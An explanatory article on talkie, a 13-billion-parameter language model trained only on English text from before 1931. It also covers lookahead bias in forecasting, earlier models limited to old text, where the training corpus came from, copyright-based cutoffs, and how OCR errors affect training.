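# talkie: a language model trained only on text from before 1931

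## What was released in April 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

talkie is a language model whose makers trained it only on English text from before 1931. A language model is a computer program that produces writing by predicting, over and over, what comes next in a passage. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie in late April 2026. Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, an article for the technology site Futurism, reproduces Duvenaud's announcement of 27 April and traces the name to the old slang for films with recorded sound.

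talkie was trained on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, unlike nearly every language model in wide use, which learned from the web. Its makers tried to exclude everything written after 31 December 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, the report released with the model, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call this kind of system a "vintage" language model, a phrase they take from the AI researcher Owain Evans. In April 2026 they knew of no larger vintage model. talkie was still modest for its time, since the next model they announced was to be on the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

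### The three models

The team published three models on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share such files.

| Model | Role | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-13b-base | base model | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 |
| talkie-1930-13b-it | chat version | the base model's text, then question-and-answer pairs from old reference works, then feedback from a modern model |
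| talkie-web-13b-base | modern twin | 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of text from the modern web |

The "13b" in each name stands for 13 billion parameters. The modern twin has the same design as the base model and took the same amount of computation to train. Its purpose is controlled comparison, according to the talkie page that describes it.

Both models trained on old text carry the Apache 2.0 licence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted the day after the announcement (Willison, 2026). Anyone may use, alter and redistribute the files, commercially or not, if they keep the licence and copyright notices. The code for running the models is free on the same terms. Running them requires a graphics card with at least 28 gigabytes of memory, which a university group or a well-equipped hobbyist could have. People without one could use a chat page on the project's website. The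 site also carried a live feed in which Claude Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, questioned talkie around the clock.

The release did not include the training text. In a post that Willison quotes, Levine promised to publish more about it later and to "do our best to share the data or at least scripts to reproduce it". In May 2026 the talkie page on Hugging Face still listed three models and no datasets. Outsiders could therefore prompt the model but could not search the training text to find out where an answer came from.

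The project is non-profit. The report thanks Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Anthropic "for support with funding and compute" but does not specify what each contributed. The team also used two versions of Anthropic's Claude to help turn the base model into the chat version.

### The authors

The report lists Levine first, Duvenaud second and Radford third. News accounts often call the team Radford's because he is by far the best known of the three. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, for instance, names all three but gives a career history only for Radford. Bild's *This Chatbot Is Frozen in 1930*, however, describes a team led by Levine. The order also differs within the project's own documents, since the notes that accompany the code list Radford first.

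Levine is an AI researcher whose account uploaded the chat version's files. Duvenaud is an associate professor at the University of Toronto who researches the governance and evaluation of advanced AI and the prevention of catastrophic risks from it, according to Duvenaud's own university page, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*. Duvenaud had recently finished a long sabbatical at Anthropic. LawZero's *David Duvenaud* records that Duvenaud led the team there that evaluates alignment, meaning whether models behave as their makers intend.

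Radford worked at OpenAI from 2016 to December 2024 and was lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Radford also worked on Whisper, which transcribes speech, and the image generator DALL-E. After leaving, Radford became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

### How a language model learns

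An example sentence is "This must be the Land of Oz," which Dorothy says in L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, a children's novel published about thirty years before talkie's cutoff.

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that the model works with. The sentence about Oz might become eight tokens, one for each of its seven words and one for the full stop, while a rarer word such as "Munchkins" might be split into two or three. talkie's training text contained 260 billion tokens.

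Training then consists of a guessing exercise. The model receives "This must be the Land of" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, " Oz", and works out a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With logarithms to base 2 the penalty comes out in bits. A model that gave " Oz" one chance in a thousand incurs a penalty of about 10 bits. If it gave the word an even chance, the penalty is 1 bit, and certainty would cost nothing. Over a whole body of text of N tokens, training tries to make the average penalty as small as possible:

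average penalty = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token *t* | all the tokens before *t*)

The only way to lower it is to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the input turns into probabilities. emptysqua.re's *What is an LLM?* explains the idea with a toy network that learns to complete the word "banana" one letter at a time, using 11 artificial neurons and 18 connections between them. The strength of each connection is a parameter. For every parameter, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would have made the right answers more probable. The training program moves all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

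talkie has about 13.3 billion of these numbers, as one can check from the size of its files. The base model takes up 53.1 gigabytes, at four bytes per parameter. The chat version stores each parameter in two bytes and takes up 26.6. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training, which for talkie comes to roughly 2 × 10²² operations. Researchers call this total the training compute, and they usually compare models at equal compute, since a model that has had more of it will tend to do better whatever it has read.

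The model learns facts and grammar without being given them explicitly, because they help it predict text. Some familiarity with English is enough to predict that a noun will follow "This must be the", but to give a high probability to " Oz" after "Land of", the model needs some trace of Baum's book in its parameters. The choice of training text matters so much because whatever a model can do with European history or arithmetic derives from regularities in the passages it had to predict.

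### Base model and chat version

A base model is trained only on this exercise, so all it does is continue a passage. Given "This must be the Land of Oz," it might add a closing quotation mark and "said Dorothy". Given a question about Oz, it might answer, or it might add four more questions as if the passage came from a school exam, since either is a plausible continuation. The sample prompts in the talkie code notes fit this behaviour. Those for the base model are unfinished sentences, such as one that begins "The effects of the automobile on public morality have", while those for the chat version are requests, such as one for the causes of the French Revolution.

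Post-training is further training that turns a base model, which continues text, into a chat model, which answers requests. Developers usually show the base model many examples of requests with suitable replies, then let it produce its own replies and reward the better ones. For an ordinary chatbot, the examples are modern, and modern people or models judge the replies. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and similar works, but relied on Claude, a modern model, for the later stages. The base model therefore suits researchers who want the least modern influence, though they have to phrase every question as a passage for it to finish.

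### The cutoff and contamination

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the latest date its training text is supposed to come from. The talkie team chose 31 December 1930 because of copyright. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a 'Vintage LLM'* explains that in the United States many works enter the public domain on 1 January of the 96th year after publication. Material from 1930 therefore became free to use at the start of 2026.

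A clean cutoff at the end of 1930 should keep anything that first appeared later out of the training data. For example, Dorothy wears silver shoes in Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, but the 1939 film changed them to ruby slippers. A model with this cutoff could have learned about the silver shoes from the book, its reviews or its sequels, but it could not have learned about the change. If it mentioned ruby slippers, the most likely explanation would be that later text had got into the training data, perhaps through a reprint with a new introduction.

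The cutoff is an upper limit and does not place talkie in the year 1930, because most of the text it learned from is older. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, written by a historian who tested talkie before its release, describes it as a "free-floating index" of ideas from across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Chatbot makers commonly supply a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can include today's date, but talkie has none. Duvenaud wrote that, as far as the team could tell, the models were "not smart enough yet" to work out their own cutoff by introspection.

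The main scientific use of an early cutoff is to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. For example, a reasoning test might ask for the missing word in "This must be the Land of ___". A model trained on the novel that contains this sentence can answer from memory, so its score is little evidence of reasoning. This problem is constant for models trained on the web, because tests circulate online with their solutions, and it leads people to overestimate what the models can do. Text from before 1931 contains no solutions to exercises in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. If a model trained only on that text solves such an exercise after seeing a few examples, it cannot be recalling the answer.

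Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". This is too strong, because they also report that talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War, so some later text got past the filters. A misdated book or a late preface can easily reveal who won an election, but it is much less likely to contain worked exercises in Python. The claim is therefore fairly accurate for programming tests and rather inaccurate for tests of predicting the events of the 1930s and 1940s. The claim also doesn't apply to questions whose answers predate the cutoff. The missing word in the sentence about Oz, for example, is as contaminated for talkie as for any other model trained on Baum's books.

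### What the authors hoped to learn

The report opens with the idea of talking to someone from the past. Evans had already raised this idea in the talk that gave vintage models their name, where, as Gizmodo quotes it, "time travel" was the first humanistic motive for building them. The hope is that a model trained on no modern text would keep to the assumptions of its period, which a present-day chatbot told to play a Victorian does not. The historian at Res Obscura thinks talkie is a considerable improvement in this respect, but warns against treating its answers as testimony. No language model has access to the inner lives of the people whose published words it learned from, and talkie simulates something closer to a collective than to any one person.

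Another hope for talkie is that it will allow experiments that models trained on the web cannot support. Because its training text stops at a known date, researchers can test how well it anticipates later events and whether it arrives at later inventions. The report's examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. The report also cites a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained up to 1911 could find general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. talkie cannot be used to test this, because general relativity had been in print for fifteen years by 1930.

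Modern language models resemble each other partly because they all learned from the web, or from the output of other models that did. Levine and colleagues ask how much of what researchers believe about language models is true of human language and culture in general, and how much is specific to this one source. To help answer this, they can compare talkie with its modern twin, which has the same design and training compute but was trained on different text. According to the code notes, the two bodies of text differ in subject matter as well as date, so a difference between the models could come from what people in 1930 did not yet know or from what they chose to print.

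## Earlier models limited to old text, up to early 2026

Economists and historians were limiting language models to old text several years before talkie. Economists needed models they could test fairly on forecasting, while historians wanted models that could write about the past without present-day assumptions. Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues released a set of models under an open licence with *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021), but most of the early work came from finance.

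### Lookahead bias

A researcher could test whether a model can predict the risks a company will face by collecting its forecasts and waiting a year. A much quicker method, which investors call a backtest, is to give the model documents from a past year and compare its answers with what happened next. A backtest only works if the model has no information from after the test date, but an ordinary language model's training text includes accounts of what happened. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, call the resulting error lookahead bias.

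In one example, they gave Meta's Llama 2 the transcript of a 5 September 2019 investor call by the video-conferencing company Zoom and asked it for the risks facing the firm over the next year. Its answer mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, a term that did not yet exist. Across company calls from September to November 2019, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the model's answers about 2020.

Sarkar and Vafa define the bias by splitting the outcome into a predictable and an unpredictable part:

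Y(t+1) = μ(X(t); I) + ε(t+1)

Here X(t) is the text the model receives, such as the transcript, and I is the information available at time t. The function μ gives the best forecast anyone could make from both, and ε is the remainder, which nobody could have foreseen. A forecast made only from X(t) and I, whether good or bad, cannot be correlated with ε, so if a model's forecasts are correlated with ε, the model must be using information from after time t.

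A test therefore needs an outcome that is nearly all ε. Sarkar and Vafa used US House elections won by between 0.5% and 2%, whose outcomes researchers commonly assume to be unpredictable. A model given only the candidates' biographies should pick the winner about half the time, but the one they tested was right 70–80% of the time. The test detects only severe cases of the bias, so a model that passes may still have it.

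Simple remedies didn't eliminate the leakage. Some remained even when the researchers told the model not to use later information. When they removed the company's name from a transcript, a model could still work out the name from a passage 70% of the time. When they removed the dates, the year that the model guessed still had a correlation of 0.79 with the real one.

The bias affects some tasks more than others. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured the probability that Llama 3.3 would answer "up" or "down" about a company on a given date instead of "unknown". For calls with investors, this probability was usually low, but its yearly average peaked in 2020, during the pandemic, and was also high in 2008, during the financial crisis. A real ability to forecast would have been most valuable in those years. *DatedGPT* (2026) estimated the effect on returns from trading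 on news headlines. The return was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when each year's headlines went to a model trained only on earlier text, and 33.0 with the latest model in the same family. About a seventh of the apparent return therefore came from using a model trained on later text.

### Yearly models in finance, and StoriesLM

The more thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each date. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) did this for every year from 2011 to 2022. The twelve models, called TiMaGPT, learned from news articles and from Wikipedia pages as they stood on 31 December of each model's year. Each model had 117 million parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of training text. This follows a common rule of thumb from the 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, that training compute is used well at about 20 tokens per parameter.

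Drinkall and colleagues also tested a method that takes less compute, training a finished model further on older text. They trained their 2022 model on another billion tokens from each earlier year, then measured the probability it assigned to the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Among models dated two years before a leader took office, the adapted ones still assigned the leader's name a much higher probability than those trained from scratch. The extra training had made the models resemble older ones without removing what they had learned about later years.

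TiMaGPT's scores on standard tests barely changed from year to year, so differences between the models came mostly from the information in their training text. But the models were weak. All of them scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a passage.

ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT extended the method to yearly models from 1999 to 2024, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a paper on similar models for Polish. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions of ChronoGPT that follow instructions. Neither the original training nor the post-training of the 1999 version used text from after 1999, so it can be tested on more than two decades of later events. The paper reports that these models perform worse than ordinary ones and recommends them as a conservative baseline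 for measuring lookahead bias. By July 2026, the models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) had reached 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and they performed nearly as well as strong open models with no date limit. That paper attributes much of the earlier models' weakness to their small scale.

The finance models used recent text, which is plentiful and usually carries the date it first appeared online. The economist Suproteem Sarkar instead trained StoriesLM on old newspapers from *American Stories* (2023), a dataset that divides scanned pages from the Library of Congress into separate articles. Sarkar trained the first model on newspapers from 1900, then trained it further on those from 1901 to produce the second, and so on until 1963, according to the *StoriesLM* model page. Training in date order keeps later text out of each model, because each inherits only what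 its predecessors learned from earlier years. TiMaGPT's comparison showed that further training goes wrong when the starting model has already learned from later text.

StoriesLM (Sarkar, 2024) grew to 125 models in its second version. All are encoders, which are suited to filling in a blank in a sentence or turning a passage into numbers for statistical analysis. An economist could use one to measure the content of a 1928 newspaper, but couldn't hold a conversation with the model.

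### Can a modern model write like an old one?

Historians have a different reason to want a model without hindsight, which is that they can't run experiments on the past itself. For example, to test whether novels about independent women changed early twentieth-century attitudes to marriage, a researcher could train one model with those novels and another without them, then compare what the two write about marriage. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) suggest this kind of experiment in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* and ask whether a modern model could be used instead. If so, historians wouldn't have to pay to train a new model for every period they study.

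They first gave GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main models, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. They also trained their own model, GPT-1914, on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. It had 774 million parameters and could only continue a passage. They then used a third model, which they had trained to estimate when prose was written, to date all the continuations.

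Underwood and colleagues compared the estimated dates with those for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. When given a passage about early film and "cold light" to continue, GPT-4o described its value for candid photographs of people and wildlife. GPT-1914's continuation, about gelatine plates and the temperature at which to develop them, was less coherent but sounded much more like a manual of the time.

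Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, did much better on the same measure. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about two thousand passages from the period, scored 0.002, slightly better than GPT-1914. However, the dating model probably relied on coarse features of style and could easily have missed an anachronistic idea.

Underwood and colleagues therefore turned to human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. One, from an encyclopedia, treats Alsace as part of Germany. Another, from 1913, describes a colourful sunrise on the moon, which was reasonable before anyone had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not seen.

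First, three experts judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. But they often disagreed, and found it difficult to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a plausible answer should be. A second group had the easier task of picking out the one answer to each question that came from a real source, when the other three came from models.

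| Source of the answer | Share of times that readers picked it as the real one |
|---|---|
| Prose from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The fine-tuned model fooled readers fairly often, but they could still tell the difference. As with TiMaGPT, further training changed the model's writing more thoroughly than its knowledge. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. Their evidence is mostly indirect, because the test with human readers did not include GPT-1914. GPT-1914 showed that a model trained on old books gets the style right, but left open whether such a model could also give sensible answers.

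Training from scratch can be inexpensive if the task is narrow. GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 on commercial computers, against $29.50 for fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues used fairly small historical collections to train useful models of how words change meaning. Conversation is harder. Underwood and colleagues point out that no authentic record exists of a person from 1914 answering questions from the twenty-first century, so any chat version has to compromise somewhere. *Chronologic* (2026), a later benchmark for historical accuracy, adds that a model trained on the past might still have difficulty producing text from any specific viewpoint within it.

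### Evans's case for vintage models

Owain Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models* combines the forecasting and historical motives. Evans defines vintage models by a date, which could be as recent as 2019 or as early as 200 AD. The talk is undated, but he treats the models of 2024 as current.

Evans is most interested in testing whether AI can forecast and invent. A model with a 2019 cutoff could receive news of the pandemic as it arrived and predict the next six months, when human forecasters often made mistakes. A model with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing, which researchers already know were good ideas. Historical data could also supply examples for training models to forecast and invent, since an ordinary base model learns only to imitate text, true or not.

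The talk also proposes measuring an idea's originality by how low a probability a model trained only on earlier text assigns to it. If a model trained on everything before Shakespeare assigned the plays a very low probability, even with hints, that would be some evidence of their originality. Another suggestion is to train a model on bodies of writing that were separate at the time. Few people in 1200 could have consulted both Chinese and European scholarship, but researchers could train a model on both and compare it with one trained on European texts alone.

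Evans accepts that leakage can never be zero. Later generations decided which documents to keep, so even a perfectly dated archive reflects what they cared about. Sarkar and Vafa describe the same problem in finance, where a collection of old articles about companies that still exist would over-represent companies that did well. Filtering by date cannot remove this bias, which also affects talkie's library books and newspapers.

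In the talk, Evans describes data and money as the main obstacles. He estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and cost over $200 million to train. talkie had well under 1% as much text. To get more training text, a developer could train a weak model on clean text from before 1900, have it paraphrase the same documents, and train a better model on the result. To save money, a developer could train one model on text up to 2021, then copy it and keep training one copy on the old text and the other on text from later years.

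### From TimeCapsuleLLM to GPT-1900

The best-known early attempt to build a model that writes in a historical style was MonadGPT, from November 2023. Its maker fine-tuned a modern model on 11,000 texts, mostly from the early modern period, according to *O brave new world, that has such chatbots in’t* (2023). It could converse in seventeenth-century style, but because it was built on a modern model, it had the weakness that Underwood and colleagues later measured. Later projects trained models from scratch.

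**TimeCapsuleLLM.** Hayk Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, began this project in 2025 and trained its models only on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. Grigorian wanted a model that "won't pretend to be old, it just will be", a remark quoted in Sloan's *selective temporal training*. The models range from 16 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* puts the training text at 90 gigabytes. Grigorian did not train the models to chat, so they only continue a passage.

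The project became known when one of its models produced text about protests in London in 1834, which Grigorian had not heard of and then found to be real. This shows that a small model can retain facts from its training text, but it is not evidence of reasoning, which was Grigorian's stated goal. Sloan doubted that the project would achieve reasoning without much more text. The models' main failure was incoherent output, partly because of flaws in the training text. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, tried the TimeCapsuleLLM dataset for a similar model and saw its performance worsen as training moved from clean books to Grigorian's files, which were full of broken words from faulty OCR. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that the 1.2-billion-parameter model still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

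**Ranke-4B** is a family of models trained by economic historians at the University of Zurich and named after Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. According to a summary of the project on daily.dev, the models have 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A historian could, for instance, put the same question to the 1929 and 1933 models to see how the Depression had changed the answers.

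*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, explains that such models are needed because historians studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed. The group trained and fine-tuned each model only on text from before its cutoff. Their essay claims that the models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than prompting does, but gives no measurements. The group promised to publish the details, the training text and the models, with some controls on access because old sources contain offensive content. Ranke-4B was the largest of these early projects, and its main shortcoming was that others had little evidence for judging it.

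Trip Venturella released **Mr. Chatterbox**, a much smaller model, in March 2026. It has about 340 million parameters and was trained on 28,035 British Library books published between 1837 and 1899, or about 2.9 billion tokens. Venturella kept only books whose scans had an OCR confidence score of at least 0.65.

Teaching the model to converse was the hard part. Willison (2026) recounts in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* that Venturella first tried the plays of Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, which supplied too few exchanges, and then dialogue from the books, which gave poor results. Venturella finally succeeded by having two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write conversations. Willison points out that this weakens Venturella's claim that the model had no training inputs from after 1899. The answers are also poor. When Willison asked how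 to behave at dinner, the model replied that such trivialities could hardly deserve attention during an evening's discourse. Willison blames the shortage of text, since the Chinchilla rule would call for about 7 billion tokens, more than twice what the model had. Venturella warns users in *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)* that some answers may be "a little wonky".

**GPT-1900**, Michael Hla's model, also known as Machina Mirabilis, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of books and newspapers. That is about seven tokens per parameter, even further below the Chinchilla rule than Mr. Chatterbox. Hla wanted to see whether the model could reason its way towards twentieth-century physics. The page for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes further training on physics texts, followed by training with examples and rewards for reasoning about experiments that nineteenth-century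 theory could not explain.

A leak is especially damaging to such an experiment, because a few pages of later physics could supply the answer. The page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model's training text included some material from after 1900. Hla therefore trained another base model on stricter data and repeated the physics training. The training text for a sister model, *GPT-1905*, has about 40 billion tokens and a cutoff just before Einstein's papers of 1905.

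### Scale and a controlled comparison

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on HellaSwag as part of their work on TypewriterLM, a newer model with a 1913 cutoff. Their comparison does not include Ranke-4B.

| Model | Parameters | Chat training | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | none | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | conversations written by modern models | 28.2% |
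| GPT-1900 (base) | 3.3 billion | none at this stage | 32.3% |
| talkie (base) | 13 billion | none at this stage | 49.8% |

The three earlier models did little better than guessing. If models this weak fail to foresee an invention or answer a historian's question, we can learn almost nothing from that about vintage models in general, because a model of the same size trained on modern text might also fail. talkie's score is much higher, and its training text comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla rule.

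Even with the better score, the cause of the earlier weakness was unclear. GPT-2 XL, which has a 2019 cutoff and less than half as many parameters as GPT-1900, scored 48.8% in the same comparison. The gap could come from the age of the text, the quality of the scans, the amount of training or questions about things that did not exist in 1900. Underwood and colleagues had the same difficulty because they compared their own small model with a far more capable commercial one. TiMaGPT kept the design and mix of sources constant, but its cutoffs were all within twelve years of each other. Measuring the effect of old text required a controlled comparison, which talkie's modern twin made possible.

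## Gathering the old text and keeping later text out

A comparison between talkie and its modern twin depends on the quality of talkie's training text. The team needed more old text than any earlier project had used. The text had to be legible enough for a model to learn from, and none of it could date from after 1930.

### Where the text came from

To gather talkie's books, periodicals, patents and other documents, Levine and colleagues built on the work of the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. They also name the Common Pile, a collection of free text for training language models. They do not state how much came from each source or which newspapers and periodicals they used, but the collections' documentation gives some idea of what was available.

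Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of 983,004 public-domain volumes, with 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. About 60% of the scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, with a peak between 1880 and 1910.

talkie's corpus draws on both the text and the catalogue data of this dataset, according to Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*. English is the main language of just under half the volumes, which contain about 415 billion characters. At roughly four characters per token, that comes to about 100 billion tokens. Well over half of talkie's 260 billion must therefore have come from elsewhere.

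*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes eight terabytes of text gathered from 30 sources. Some of these sources match the kinds of text talkie was trained on, including US patents dating back to 1782, 40 million pages of American court decisions, and books from before 1929 that the Internet Archive scanned for the member libraries of HathiTrust, a shared digital library. But much of the Common Pile is modern, such as program code, online discussions and transcripts of YouTube videos, and the patents and court decisions continue to the present. The talkie team therefore had to select by date within sources as well as choose between them.

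*Chronologic* gives the range of talkie's training text as 1831 to 1930 and suggests that the later decades probably make up more of it, because publishers produced more books over that period. This would help explain why talkie's attempts at nineteenth-century prose tend to sound more modern than real passages from the time. The corpus probably also leans towards American text. Harvard's collection does, as Luo and colleagues note about their own model, and the patents and court decisions in the Common Pile are American.

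The talkie team had not published its corpus by the end of May 2026, but other makers of vintage models have been more open. Hla's *Pre-1900 Corpus*, the training text for GPT-1900, lists a year, title, source and OCR score for each document. Luo and colleagues released the 54-billion-token corpus behind TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff.

### Why the cutoff is 1930 and the language is English

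The cutoff follows from the 95-year American copyright term, which ended for works from 1930 at the start of 2026. LLRX's *January 1 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025) lists William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* and the first four Nancy Drew novels among the works that entered the public domain then. The same reasoning would move the cutoff forward a year each January, so a model released in 2027 could include works from 1931.

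The date therefore has no particular historical meaning. It falls fourteen months after the Wall Street crash, when newspapers were full of the Depression but nobody knew how long it would last. The end of 1928 would have been a better choice for testing a model on the causes of the Depression. A historian of the Second World War might have preferred 1938, but copyright ruled that out.

The rule also applies only in the United States. Lowry-Duda and colleagues warn that some of Harvard's public-domain volumes may still be in copyright elsewhere. Britain, for instance, protects a book for 70 years after its author's death. Christie died in 1976, so *The Murder at the Vicarage* remains in copyright there until the end of 2046.

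Copyright status is also an unreliable guide to a document's date. Kandpal and colleagues point out that works by US federal employees are in the public domain from the start. A congressional report from 1965 is therefore as free to use as a novel from 1925. In Harvard's public-domain collection, the number of volumes drops sharply in the 1930s but does not reach zero. A developer who selected text only by copyright status would therefore include some later text, much of it probably from official publications.

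The team limited this version of talkie mainly to English because checking the data requires "deep familiarity with source documents", and all three authors are native English speakers. A team that doesn't know German, for example, might miss a post-war term in a German book's preface that a German speaker would notice. In Harvard's collection alone, keeping only English discards about half the volumes, and with them most of what people outside the English-speaking world wrote for each other. Some text in other languages remains, since English books of the period often quote whole paragraphs of Latin and Greek.

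### What faulty transcription does to a model

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page had to be transcribed from paper. Most large collections used OCR for this, usually older systems that work well on clean scans with a simple layout and badly on almost everything else. Levine and colleagues show a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* as an example. In the transcription, "a lovely emerald-green" became "a l^^ely e^merald ^reen", and "said Dorothy" became "said^Dor(|tliy".

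Errors like this waste training. "Dorothy" might take one or two tokens, while "Dor(|tliy" might take half a dozen. A model can't learn to predict the "(|", because it came from a mark on the paper or a worn piece of type. The penalty for failing to predict it therefore stays high, and the resulting changes to the parameters teach the model nothing about English or Oz. The model also gets one fewer example of Dorothy's name, and if each copy of the book garbles the name differently, it has little chance to learn that all these strings refer to the same girl.

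To measure the damage, the team trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results over 63 tests.

| Transcription of the training text | Average learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Human transcription | 100% |
| Conventional OCR, cleaned with simple rules | 68% |
| Conventional OCR, uncleaned | 30% |

In the text, Levine and colleagues round the middle figure to 70%. The cleaning used regular expressions, which are rules for finding and replacing patterns of characters. One rule might delete every caret, which would correct "e^merald" but turn "l^^ely" into "lely" and "^reen" into "reen". Another might rejoin words that a printer had hyphenated at the end of a line. Even these crude rules recovered more than half of the loss. They take very little computing power to run, and a developer can write them without a modern language model, which might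 introduce later knowledge.

The percentages are harder to interpret because Levine and colleagues never define learning efficiency. In the text they describe it as the share of performance that a model achieves "for a given amount of compute". It can't be a simple ratio of test scores, at least on multiple-choice tests. If a test has four options per question and the model trained on human transcriptions gets 45% right, 30% of that score would be 13.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

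The ratio might apply only to the part of the score above guessing. In the same example, the model trained on uncleaned OCR would then score 25 + 0.3 × 20 = 31%. Or the ratio might compare the compute needed to reach a given score. The model could then still reach 45%, but would need 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, as much training, and about 1.4 times as much after cleaning. The team could therefore make up for bad transcription by training for longer, as long as it had new text to use. If the ratio compares scores, the experiment measures how far behind the models were at one point, but not whether they would catch up.

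The report also doesn't give the size of the models, the amount of text, the names of the 63 tests, any margin of error, or the titles of the texts used. Human transcriptions exist mainly for well-known books, such as those volunteers have typed or corrected for Project Gutenberg, a free online library. If the experiment used such books, it may underestimate the loss on newspapers, whose narrow columns and cheap printing are much harder for OCR. The large gap between 30% and 100% is good evidence that transcription matters, but the exact figures shouldn't be applied to talkie as a whole.

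Badly scanned books can also be thrown out instead of cleaned. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books that scored above 92 for OCR quality, both before and after correction, and dropped paragraphs shorter than 100 characters. Their corpus has 54 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as talkie's, partly because of this filtering and their earlier cutoff. Levine and colleagues do not say whether they set a similar threshold.

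Some of the text was in better condition than the page from *Oz*. Cargnelutti and colleagues had already corrected Harvard's English books by machine. Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured the effect by scoring how close the text came to 1.25 tokens per word, since broken words raise the token count. The correction raised the score for English from 90 to 97.

### Why the team did not use modern transcription

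Newer systems transcribe old pages much more accurately. They are vision-language models, which take in an image of the page and write out its text one token at a time, as a chatbot writes an answer. When part of the page is unclear, the model relies more on patterns learned from modern text to predict what comes next.

Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to "hallucinate modern facts into our corpus". They give no examples, but a system might, for instance, transcribe a smudged "the World War" in a book from 1922 as "World War I", which would reveal that there was a second war. Conventional OCR might instead produce "the Wor1d VVar", which is garbled but contains no information from after 1922.

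The usual measure for comparing transcription systems, the character error rate, does not reveal this problem. It is the share of characters that a system gets wrong, so on a page of 3,000 characters, adding " I" to "World War" changes the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A system that invents a fact on every page could therefore score much better than one that misreads letters but invents nothing. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examines such hallucinations in historical documents from Uruguay.

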